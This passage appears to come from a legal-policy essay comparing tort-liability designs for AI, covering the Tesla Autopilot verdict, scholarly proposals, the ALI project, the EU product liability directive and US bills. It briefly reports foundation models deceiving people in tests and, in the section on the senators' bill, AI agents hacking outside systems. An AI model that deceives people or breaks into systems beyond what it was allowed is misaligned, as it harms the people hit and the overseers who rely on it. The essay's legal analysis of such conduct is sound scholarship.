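Joint and several liability protects an innocent victim when a defendant is bankrupt, but it can make a slightly careless company pay the other defendants' shares. Several liability prevents this by limiting each defendant to its own share. The choice matters for AI because many parties may contribute to one system. If a hobbyist with no money built an important part of it, several liability would leave the victim to bear the hobbyist's share of the loss.

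### The Tesla verdict

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami had to divide the blame for a crash between the maker of an automated system and its user. In April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while reaching for a phone he had dropped, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which then struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo suffered serious injuries.

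The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla replied in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) that McGee was the only cause of the crash. He had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla said that no car in the world could have prevented the crash in 2019.

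In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the losses from the death at $59 million and Angulo's losses at $70 million, a total of $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for the death and $23.1 million for Angulo, or about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to roughly $243 million.

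McGee's share came to about $86 million. He had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant at the trial. Florida had abolished joint and several liability for most negligence cases in 2006, so the victims couldn't collect his share from Tesla. According to Marquette University Law School, most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers themselves. A driver with 67% of the blame would recover nothing in most states.

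Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

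The division of blame also affects the dispute over punitive damages. Tesla and the attorneys general say that Florida law caps them at three times the compensatory damages after subtracting McGee's share. That cap would be about $128 million, which would cut the punitive award by $72 million. If the court instead used the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the cap would be $387 million and the award could stand. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount Tesla owes in compensatory damages, about $43 million.

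Tesla's argument that McGee was the only cause is unconvincing by itself. A crash can have two causes, and a system for keeping drivers attentive is useful because some drivers stop paying attention. Tesla's better argument is that the victims didn't prove their proposed safeguards would have changed what McGee did. The jury evidently disagreed, but the percentages it assigned don't show how much each safeguard mattered.

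An experiment suggests that people may be too lenient towards the machine in such cases. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame in hypothetical crashes where a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. McGee's 67% share fits this pattern, but he was also speeding and not watching the road, so the verdict doesn't show that the jury was biased. The participants saw no trial evidence and didn't deliberate, so the experiment is limited evidence of what jurors would do.

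### When someone meant to do harm

Tesla could reduce the damages it owes by blaming a careless driver, but OpenAI may not be able to do the same by blaming a gunman. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a man shot in a Walmart car park sued over poor security. The Florida Supreme Court refused to let the negligent defendants shift part of the blame to the gunman, because their fault was failing to guard against this sort of crime. If jurors compared a careless shop with a gunman, they would probably assign nearly all the blame to the gunman, who is unlikely to be able to pay.

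Florida's legislature changed this rule in 2023 for owners and operators of property, but the change doesn't appear to cover a chatbot's developer. If a jury would put 10% of the blame for a $20 million loss on OpenAI, the company would owe $2 million if the court divided the damages and $20 million if it didn't.

California also treats intentional torts differently from negligence when dividing non-financial losses. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), a jury found that a sheriff's deputy had committed battery while restraining a man who died. It put 20% of the blame on the deputy and awarded $8 million for the family's non-financial losses. A negligent defendant would have owed 20% of that, or $1.6 million. The California Supreme Court held the deputy liable for the full $8 million because the rule limiting defendants to their share of non-financial losses doesn't protect people who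 commit intentional torts.

The rule makes sense for a person who chose to use force, but it is harder to justify when a court merely attributes intent to an AI system. Suppose a hospital robot lifts an unwilling visitor, and a jury assigns 20% of the blame to the hospital and 80% to the robot's manufacturer. In negligence, the hospital would pay 20% of the damages for the visitor's distress. If the court instead treated the contact as battery and held the hospital liable for it, the hospital might have to pay all the damages, even though nobody there meant to touch the visitor.

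## Choosing between one liability rule for AI and several

A legislature that wanted to simplify the law governing the pharmacy incident could merge existing torts, so that all four victims sued under the same rule whether a person or a machine had harmed them. It could instead write a single rule for harm caused by AI and leave the rest of tort law alone, but that can make the law more complicated. The Raines pleaded seven counts against OpenAI. If California had a special tort for AI, they would probably have pleaded eight, and the two sides could also have argued about what counts as AI.

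Reformers do add categories in this way. The British Columbia Law Institute, a Canadian law reform agency, concluded that negligence and product liability could deal with harm from AI with some changes, such as a presumption that helps victims when nobody can explain what a system did. But it also recommended a new tort remedy for people who suffer discrimination from biased AI output that human rights legislation doesn't cover. The remedy may well be worth having, but it would add another separate tort.

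### Sugarman's two grounds, applied to AI

Sugarman's scheme merges torts. He never wrote about AI, but under his scheme a person harmed by AI would have to show either that a developer, deployer or user was at fault, or that the harm belonged to a class for which people are liable without fault.

The main attraction is that courts would not have to separate AI cases from other cases, so the victim of a false email could sue before finding out whether a person or a program wrote it.

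Deciding when AI should come under strict liability is harder. Sugarman's test is whether people have a special expectation that the defendant will pay, and each of his existing groups suggests a different answer.

Employees are the closest comparison for AI agents. A business that gives an agent work its staff used to do can expect customers to hold it responsible for the results. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that it wasn't responsible for wrong advice about bereavement fares from the chatbot on its website. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline compensate the passenger because it had not taken reasonable care. The case therefore supports the expectation that a company will answer for its chatbot, but not that it will have to pay even if it was careful. Employers also pay only for wrongs their employees commit, so a court would have to decide what counts as a wrong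 by an AI agent before a careful pharmacy had to pay for its agent's mistakes.

The third Restatement's strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as using explosives, doesn't apply to activities in common use. Explosives are therefore a poor comparison for chatbots, which are widely used, but a better one for training the most powerful models, which only a handful of companies do.

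For packaged goods, the answer depends on who the victim is. Someone who opens a bottle of lemonade expects no glass in it, whereas the usual warnings lower chatbot users' expectations. The pharmacy patient probably expected the right dose regardless of how the pharmacy produced it.

Sugarman's test therefore gives a plausible case for strict liability when a business uses an agent to serve the public, and a weaker one when people ask a general chatbot for advice. But both conclusions rest on guesses about what people expect. Researchers could survey people about who should pay when a careful pharmacy gives a wrong dose, though the answers might change once people learned how much the extra protection would add to the price of their medicine.

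### Making negligence the main rule

Ramakrishnan would also rely mainly on one tort, but he starts from existing negligence law. His article is about foundation models, the general-purpose models that most current AI systems are built on. The same model can answer questions, write software and act as an agent, and he thinks only a rule as general as reasonable care can cover all those uses.

The duty of care leaves out most financial and emotional harm. In one example, a shop installs a "detention bot" that locks the doors when it flags a customer for suspected theft. The developer carelessly failed to test the bot, and it detains a customer who did nothing suspicious. The customer can't sue the developer for false imprisonment, because the developer didn't intend to confine anyone. A negligence claim would probably fail too, because courts have mostly refused to treat careless confinement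 as negligence.

Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. The customer would have to prove that the developer was careless, but not that anyone meant to lock the doors.

He doesn't want a general duty to prevent financial or emotional harm. A general duty to avoid causing severe distress could make a company liable for retiring a chatbot that its users had become attached to. A general duty not to enable fraud could let victims sue a programming teacher whose pupil later committed fraud.

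He singles out developers partly because they made the agent and its tendency to misbehave, whereas an employer only hires someone. Many developers have also promised governments to guard against such behaviour. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let victims of a fraud sue an investment bank for supervising its employee carelessly. Their losses were purely financial, but the bank allegedly knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. Researchers have already observed foundation models deceiving people in tests, so developers could hardly call such behaviour unforeseeable.

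His other change would let a victim take a negligence claim to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model clearly malfunctioned. Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could combine. Under one, the model did something that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it. Under the other, it violated a clear safety expectation of its users or other people. A wrong dose fits the second definition better, since giving one by accident isn't normally a crime. In a stronger version of the proposal, a clear malfunction would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

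The wider duty would close gaps, but it would also bring the requirements of many old torts into negligence. To decide whether an agent's message resembled fraud, a court would have to consider what fraud requires, including knowledge that the statement was false, and work out what knowledge means for a program. Ramakrishnan thinks that an agent able to pursue goals can have intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. Even if he is right, courts would have to do the same work for privacy, false imprisonment and every other tort they borrowed from. But victims would no longer have to find a human who had the required knowledge or intent, which would be a considerable improvement on the present law.

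The duty would also treat machines differently from people. If a security guard carelessly locked a customer in, the customer would usually still have no claim. Ramakrishnan notes that a few courts have considered a general duty not to confine people carelessly, which would help customers whether a guard or an AI system locked them in. Sugarman's scheme would also help both groups, without a special rule for AI.

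### Different rules for different uses

Abraham and Sharkey oppose the search for a single rule. They say that tort law moved over a long period from many rules to a nearly uniform standard of care, and argue that AI calls for some movement back towards several rules. They think it would usually be unworkable to treat all AI as a product, or all of it as a service, or to give all of it an immunity like the one in Section 230. They would use negligence, products liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on what the system does and what kind of harm it causes.

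Supporters of several rules argue that AI systems have too little in common for a single rule. A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian before anyone has time to react, while a chatbot's false accusation does damage only if somebody believes it. Liability for false accusations may also discourage useful speech, which isn't a concern when a car fails to brake.

But one system can fall on both sides of such a line. Suppose a car's voice assistant tells the driver that a flooded road is open, and the car then drives into the water. Lawyers could argue at length over whether this was a driving error or bad advice. For Abraham and Sharkey themselves, "the critical question" is whether tort law can manage such different rules for what looks like one subject.

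Kyle Logue, a law professor at the University of Michigan, offers a principle for deciding where different liability rules should apply. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, he argues that makers and deployers of AI should pay for all physical injuries arising from its use, regardless of fault, because three conditions hold.

| Condition | How it applies to a self-driving taxi |
|---|---|
| The business can prevent injuries more cheaply than anyone else, and liability will make it do so | The company can change the software, while a passenger can do little |
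| Liability or cost won't make consumers more careful | A passenger's health insurer doesn't charge more for riding in a riskier taxi |
| The remaining risk consists of separate accidents that an insurer can cover | One crash doesn't normally make others more likely |

Logue would put this into a federal statute modelled on workers' compensation, which pays employees injured at work regardless of who was to blame. Officials would decide claims and pay set amounts, including an amount for pain, and victims would lose their state tort claims for the injuries covered. Unlike a new AI tort added to the existing ones, the statute would reduce the number of claims an injured person could plead.

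Logue reaches a different conclusion about AI that gives financial advice. He would impose liability for careless or disloyal advice, and liability without proof of fault when the system carries out an instruction wrongly. But nearly all the system's clients lose money together when markets crash, and a rule that made the adviser pay for those losses would make it an insurer against market crashes. Logue's conditions apply to any product or service, so they don't depend on a definition of AI, although his proposed statute does.

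His third condition seems less likely to hold for software than for taxis driven by people. A faulty update could send thousands of cars through red lights on the same morning, and those crashes would not be separate risks. The statute would avoid arguments about fault, but people would still argue about which injuries arose from AI. If a seriously ill patient dies after an AI system recommends a treatment, someone has to decide whether the recommendation or the illness caused the death. Workers' compensation has similar disputes about back pain and heart attacks.

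### Strict liability for the most dangerous AI

Gabriel Weil would rather apply strict liability to advanced AI as a category. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), he argues that the law has to change before AI companies will be held responsible for what their systems do and for the catastrophic risks they create. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) gives general readers a simpler version of the argument, that AI companies should bear the risk instead of society because they are pursuing vast revenues.

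The economic argument is about how much of an activity people do, rather than how carefully they do it. Ramakrishnan illustrates it with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because the view is nicer. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk, but no court would call a careful driver negligent for choosing them. Under strict liability, the driver would have to weigh the view against the risk of accidents. Weil thinks AI is similar. A model may behave dangerously in ways nobody knows how to predict or prevent, and then a court can't name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take.

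Ramakrishnan replies that the release itself can be negligent. Society accepts scenic drives, but it doesn't accept "nobody could make it safe" as an excuse for putting a dangerous product on the market, and the Pennsylvania ruling on dangerous drugs supports this. The reply seems right for a model with an obvious and serious risk. Weil's argument is stronger when each release looks defensible by itself but the companies together release too much too quickly, because a jury hearing about one injury is badly placed to judge the overall amount and pace of releases.

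Ramakrishnan also worries that strict liability for misuse would suppress benefits that developers can't charge for. A model that finds flaws in software helps hackers, but it also helps people who repair those flaws, and the repairs protect millions of others who pay the developer nothing. A developer that had to pay for every attack made with the model might withhold it even if it did more good than harm.

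Another dispute concerns disasters that would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm, and who can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns below show what each choice would cost, assuming the developer can't lose more than $5 billion in damages.

| Safety programme | Price | Remaining chance of disaster | Price plus expected harm to society | Price plus developer's expected damages under strict liability |
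|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one. Under a negligence rule, the developer could escape liability altogether by taking enough care. If courts accepted the advanced programme as enough care, the developer would buy it, since its $50 million cost is less than the $60 million that the basic programme would cost the developer in total.

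Ramakrishnan takes this as an advantage of negligence, but the advantage is limited. The Hand formula would require the comprehensive programme, which costs another $150 million and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. Under that standard, the developer would do better to choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. No rule that only makes the developer pay damages could justify spending $200 million on the comprehensive programme, because the developer's expected damages are only $100 million even if it takes no precautions. Ramakrishnan accepts that bankruptcy remains a severe problem under negligence, which is one of his reasons for wanting regulation as well.

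Weil has proposed punitive damages as a partial answer. If a model caused $1 million of harm in an incident that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $20 billion, a court could add $20 million, the expected cost of the larger disaster. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. But nobody would know whether the chance had been one in a thousand or one in a million, and that estimate would determine nearly the whole award.

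Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, objects to strict liability for all AI because an AI-enabled treadmill and an AI demolition robot create very different risks. He also thinks that negligence and products liability work better for new technology than their critics expect, and that legislatures can write special rules for potential catastrophes. Finally, he argues that strict liability only for AI would create a "bifurcated tort system", which he believes no current theory of tort could justify.

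For example, suppose two patients receive the same wrong dose from different pharmacies, both of which took every reasonable precaution. A technician made an understandable slip at one pharmacy, and an AI agent did at the other. Under strict liability for AI, only the second patient would receive compensation, although the injuries and the pharmacies' conduct were the same.

Tort law is already divided in this way to some extent. A firm that demolishes a building with explosives is strictly liable, while a firm that uses hammers usually isn't, because explosives are more dangerous. A rule for models able to help someone build a biological weapon would also be based on danger, so it would mostly avoid Henderson's objection. The objection would apply more fully to a rule for everything that uses machine learning, including the treadmill, because that rule would not be based on danger.

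### Insurance, compensation funds and contract

All these proposals are based on the assumption that a victim should recover from whoever caused the harm. Mark Geistfeld thinks reformers have paid too little attention to what that costs. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* summarises his argument that the usual case for strict liability omits how much the extra liability would raise the cost of compensating people through insurance.

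If the pharmacy patient's health insurer pays the medical bills, it mostly has to confirm that the treatment took place. A liability insurer may also have to pay lawyers and experts to argue about what caused the injury. Liability insurance also covers pain, which hardly anyone buys insurance for themselves against. Customers eventually pay for all this through higher prices. Logue accepts that cost because health insurers don't charge people more for using dangerous AI, so their premiums do nothing to make AI safer. He and Geistfeld therefore disagree about whether liability would prevent enough accidents to justify the extra cost of insurance, which researchers could in principle measure.

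Sugarman argued for much of his career that social insurance should replace lawsuits over personal injury. Since 1974, New Zealand has had a system like this, which pays people injured in accidents regardless of fault and largely bars them from suing for compensation. Ramakrishnan cites a similar proposal for AI by Jin Yoshikawa, who would use universal no-fault insurance in place of most lawsuits over the injuries it covered. The patient would receive money quickly and wouldn't need to know whether the model, the chain or a mistyped prescription was to blame. But if taxpayers funded the scheme, the chain would have no reason to add its confirmation step unless a regulator required it or the scheme charged careless businesses more.

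A fund only for AI injuries would repeat Henderson's problem, because someone hurt by an ordinary machine couldn't claim from it. A general fund like New Zealand's would avoid that, but it would mostly help the patient, because New Zealand's scheme doesn't compensate people for a lost reputation or lost business.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has written about AI regulation with Ramakrishnan, would rely more on contract. The pharmacy chain and the model company can agree in advance who pays for which failures, and they know more about the system than a jury will. The model company could also offer a lower price to chains that add a confirmation step. Contract works less well for people outside the agreement. The customer and the doctor never could negotiate with the model company, and a contract between the chain and the model company can't take away their claims against either business.

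The laboratory needs a new tort least, since it can insure against interruptions. Henderson expects insurance to cover most cases where AI causes a loss but nobody has committed a tort. The customer is harder to help, because people don't usually insure their reputations against a pharmacy's mistake.

### When liability discourages investigation

Sharkey expects the threat of lawsuits to make developers look for dangers, as it does with drug companies. Ramakrishnan warns that it can also discourage them from looking, because plaintiffs can use what they find against them. If a developer tests its model and finds that it sometimes encourages delusions, the test report could help to prove that the model caused an injury. It would also show that the company knew of the risk, which might expose it to punitive damages.

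Celone, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Candor*, describe the same problem as it arises after an incident. To repair a system, engineers need to find and record the root cause, but their analysis can help a claimant prove fault or a defective design. Celone and colleagues argue that companies therefore produce too little formal knowledge about incidents, and their boards lack information they need to oversee the business.

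Both effects probably exist. A company has a reason to investigate if a court would blame it for missing a danger, and a reason not to if the court would never learn that the danger could have been found. Sharkey's example depends partly on regulators, who make drug companies run trials before selling a drug. Ramakrishnan notes that AI developers face much weaker requirements. Outsiders also know less about the most advanced models than about most drugs, so they depend heavily on the developers' own research.

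Strict liability would remove some of developers' incentive to avoid looking for harm, because victims wouldn't need evidence of fault. But victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and evidence that the developer knew of the risk would still increase punitive damages. Ramakrishnan doesn't think any choice of tort solves the problem. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that cause harm and didn't look for it, report it, or hire independent investigators. Above all, he wants a regulator or independent experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating properly.

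His warning applies to every design considered here, and it is a reason not to judge a liability rule only by how many victims it compensates. A rule that paid every victim in full could still leave people unaware of future dangers.

### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute has its own project to organise liability for AI, which its Council approved in October 2024. The Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the project will produce a set of Principles, mainly for legislatures, government agencies and private organisations. Geistfeld, who leads the project, said there were not yet enough court decisions to restate.

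Ramakrishnan has since joined Geistfeld as a second reporter, the American Law Institute's term for the people who write its drafts. Geistfeld wants to revive a form of strict products liability based on what consumers expect, whereas Ramakrishnan prefers negligence but is open to strict liability for some egregious malfunctions. The Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists participants including Sharkey, Abraham, Simons and Oliphant, and lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

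The project aims to find principles in existing tort law for deciding who is responsible for harm caused by AI. For now it covers only bodily injury and property damage. The Institute is leaving defamation and privacy to a separate Restatement, and its members approved a first part, on defamation, in May 2026. This keeps each project manageable but preserves the division between torts. The AI Principles would cover the pharmacy patient's claim, and perhaps the doctor's if damaged records count as property damage. The customer would have to rely on the defamation Restatement, and the laboratory's claim is for pure economic loss, which the Institute covered in another volume.

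The latest draft described in the American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026) is Preliminary Draft No. 2, which participants discussed on 26 June 2026. Five of its eight sections are introductory and deal with AI models and systems, replacing an earlier focus on computer algorithms. The other three address whether AI is a product or a service, the question the judge in *Garcia* had to answer, but don't yet define a defect. After two years, the project had not reached the rules that decide whether a victim wins. The participants were due to meet again on 30 October.

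### The pharmacy losses under four designs

The table below applies the first four designs to the pharmacy incident. It assumes that the chain and the model company were both careless, that nobody at either company meant harm or knew the accusation was false, and that the model is advanced enough for Weil's rule. The third design combines Abraham and Sharkey's approach with Logue's statute. The proposals don't discuss these exact facts, so the results are inferences.

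| Loss | Sugarman's two grounds | Ramakrishnan's wider negligence | Different rules by use and harm | Strict liability for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's injury, $200,000 | Wins by proving fault | Wins by proving fault, and the wrong dose may be enough evidence | Receives a set amount without proving fault | Wins without proving fault |
| Customer's reputation, $50,000 | Wins by proving fault, unless the court protects warnings between pharmacies | May win if the accusation resembles a deliberate lie | Needs defamation, and probably loses | Needs defamation, and probably loses |
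| Doctor's records system, $10,000 | Wins by proving fault | Probably wins by proving fault, because the break-in resembles a crime | May win in negligence | Wins without proving fault if the court treats the damage as physical |
| Laboratory's lost business, $90,000 | Wins by proving fault, unless the court gives a policy reason to refuse | Probably loses | Probably loses | Probably loses |

If both companies had been careful, none of the four victims would recover under Ramakrishnan's design. The same is true of Sugarman's, unless the court treated the agent like an employee. The patient would still recover under the other two designs.

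The designs most generous to the patient don't necessarily give the chain the strongest incentive to be careful. If the chain alone had to pay all four victims whenever it was careless, as it might under Sugarman's scheme, its $60,000 confirmation step would save it $105,000 a year. Under Logue's statute, the chain would owe the patient compensation whether or not it took the step, so the step would save at most $50,000. A successful negligence claim by the doctor would raise that to at most $53,000, so the chain would still save money by leaving the step out.

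## Writing a reorganised rule into statute

Whichever design a legislature prefers, it has to decide which systems the new rule covers, which harms it compensates, who pays, what a victim must prove and whether the old torts still apply alongside it. The most developed recent example is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a product liability law from 1985. A directive sets out what the laws of the EU's member countries must achieve, and the countries have until 9 December 2026 to comply with this one.

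The nearest American equivalent is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by an AI system, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee.

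### Which systems

The Directive counts all software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. It therefore doesn't have to define AI, and a company can't avoid the Directive by calling its AI system a service. This also avoids Henderson's objection to a separate tort system for AI, because an AI-enabled treadmill and an ordinary one come under the same rule. The AI LEAD Act covers only AI systems, so lawyers could argue about whether a treadmill contains one.

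However, the Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, exclude information from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in 2021, after a newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes and a reader who did so had a bad skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would argue that the answer was information, like the article, and the user would reply that faulty software had produced it. The American dispute about products and speech would therefore continue in a narrower form. The pharmacy patient has a stronger claim because the agent itself changed the dose.

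The 2024 text applied the new rules to products that reached the market after 9 December 2026 and kept the old rules for those that arrived before that date, so neither set of rules covered a product launched on the day itself. The European Union corrected the mistake in May 2026, and the new rules apply from 9 December. A model already on sale before then stays under the old rules until someone modifies it substantially. An update or the system's own continued learning can count as a substantial modification.

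The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. This exclusion addresses Ramakrishnan's worry about hobbyists, though a victim who used the free software directly may have nobody to sue under the Directive.

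A legislature worried mainly about disasters could cover far fewer systems. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model state bill that does this. The bill would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm, so it would not help a patient who received one wrong dose.

### Which harms

The Directive compensates individuals, but not companies, for three kinds of damage:

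- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything the owner uses only for work
- destruction or corruption of data, except data that someone uses professionally

Compensation covers resulting financial losses, such as lost wages, and pain if national law allows it. The new law drops the old €500 threshold for property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Because the new law refers to psychological health, someone who developed psychosis after using a chatbot could claim without any physical injury, although they would still have to prove a defect and a causal link.

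If the pharmacy incident happened in Europe, only the patient could claim under the Directive. It doesn't cover lost reputation, professional data such as the doctor's records, or purely financial losses such as the laboratory's. The Directive would therefore cover $200,000 of the $350,000 and leave the other $150,000 to existing national law.

This restriction matters for agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Under the Directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people, but not for the money the agent loses.

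A Senate draft from 2026 takes the opposite approach. According to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, developers would face claims over physical injury, property damage, financial harm, reputational injury and psychological anguish. All four pharmacy victims have such losses. But the list sets no limit on claims for financial harm, so a court would still have to decide whether that term includes lost business at a laboratory that had no dealings with the developer. If it does, developers would face the open-ended claims that the California Supreme Court refused to allow in the gas leak cases.

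### Which defendants

Under the Directive, the victim can sue the manufacturer of the product and the manufacturer of a defective component. A company that puts its name on someone else's product counts as a manufacturer too. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

A company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer. If the pharmacy chain built its agent, it would therefore be liable in Europe as a manufacturer once it started using the agent commercially. In California, the chain could answer a strict liability claim by saying that it provides a service and never distributed the agent. The European provisions could also apply to an AI company that injures someone while using an unreleased model in its business, a situation Ramakrishnan identified as one of the gaps in American products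 liability. They don't help the victims of a thief who steals a model before its developer has released it or put it to use.

Under the Directive, when several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Manufacturers can't remove the victim's rights by contract, and a third person's carelessness doesn't reduce what they owe. If these rules had applied to the Tesla crash in Key Largo, and the court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million in compensatory damages instead of $42.6 million, despite the driver's 67% share of the blame. But the Directive provides only compensation, so it would not have supported the $200 million in punitive damages.

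The AI LEAD Act concentrates liability on developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that deployers may be liable if they modify a system without permission or misuse it. Otherwise they can ask the court to dismiss them from the case, provided the developer is available and solvent. This is simple for victims, but it could excuse the pharmacy chain, which was best placed to add a confirmation step. Any legal incentive for the chain to add one would then have to come from state law.

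Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat developers of frontier models as manufacturers unless a third party had substantially altered the model. It would also authorise joint and several liability among the businesses involved. Lawyers would argue about what counts as altering a model. For example, a company that builds an agent on a model may leave the model's numerical settings unchanged but give it instructions, passwords and tools that change what it does.

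### What standard

A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, however careful the manufacturer was. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer couldn't use warnings to lower the standard, although it could under Geistfeld's test.

Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. A developer might raise this defence for a model whose behaviour surprised everyone. But according to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A developer that knew its model was unpredictable would also struggle to show that the danger was undiscoverable. Countries may remove this defence for particular kinds of product if they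 can justify doing so.

The AI LEAD Act keeps several standards. Bexis (2025) lists four grounds of liability: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective condition that makes a product unreasonably dangerous. The Act has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, though these are rare in AI models. Claimants would still have a reason to plead every ground that might succeed, so much of the overlap in the ChatGPT complaints would recur under the Act.

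A few words in a statute can also reduce claimants' rights. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB3502, would make a developer liable in "any products liability action" only if the claimant proves certain listed facts, beginning with a failure to take reasonable care over the design. The words "only if" make the list exhaustive, so a bill that appears to create liability could prevent claimants from using broader grounds that a court would otherwise have accepted.

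### The senators' push over rogue agents

In September 2026, after AI companies disclosed several cases of their agents hacking outside systems, some senators proposed a rule for that harm alone. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should pay for the damage. The bill he had announced the day before would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

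The main obstacle under existing law is the intent requirement in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that the reports on OpenAI's agents would read like a criminal indictment if they had described employees. But Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department cybercrime official, said in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not expect a charge under the present statute. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagreed, arguing that a company that has already seen its agents hack someone can hardly claim not to know that they might do it again. This is the same argument Starbuck made about notice, applied to hacking.

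Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced their bill around the time of the hearing (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and impose both civil and criminal liability, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

| Defendant | When it would be liable for hacking by an agent |
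|---|---|
| Operator | It knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss |
| Developer | It failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack |

The test for developers is closer to negligence than to the recklessness Hawley had announced. In the pharmacy incident, it would help the doctor sue the model company, which could hardly deny by late 2026 that it should have known what agents can do. The doctor would have more trouble suing the chain, whose staff probably didn't know that the agent would break into anything. The bill would not help the customer, although the same agent made the false accusation.

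Other proposals are more general. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. A draft CLAIM Act by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). They call this a "duty of care", but an official could check compliance before anyone was hurt. Congress would have to decide separately whether victims could sue over a breach.

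### Rules of proof and the withdrawn directive

The Directive still requires the claimant to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but it makes the last two easier to prove. Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must also presume certain facts, which the defendant can try to disprove.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
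|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of damage | A causal link |
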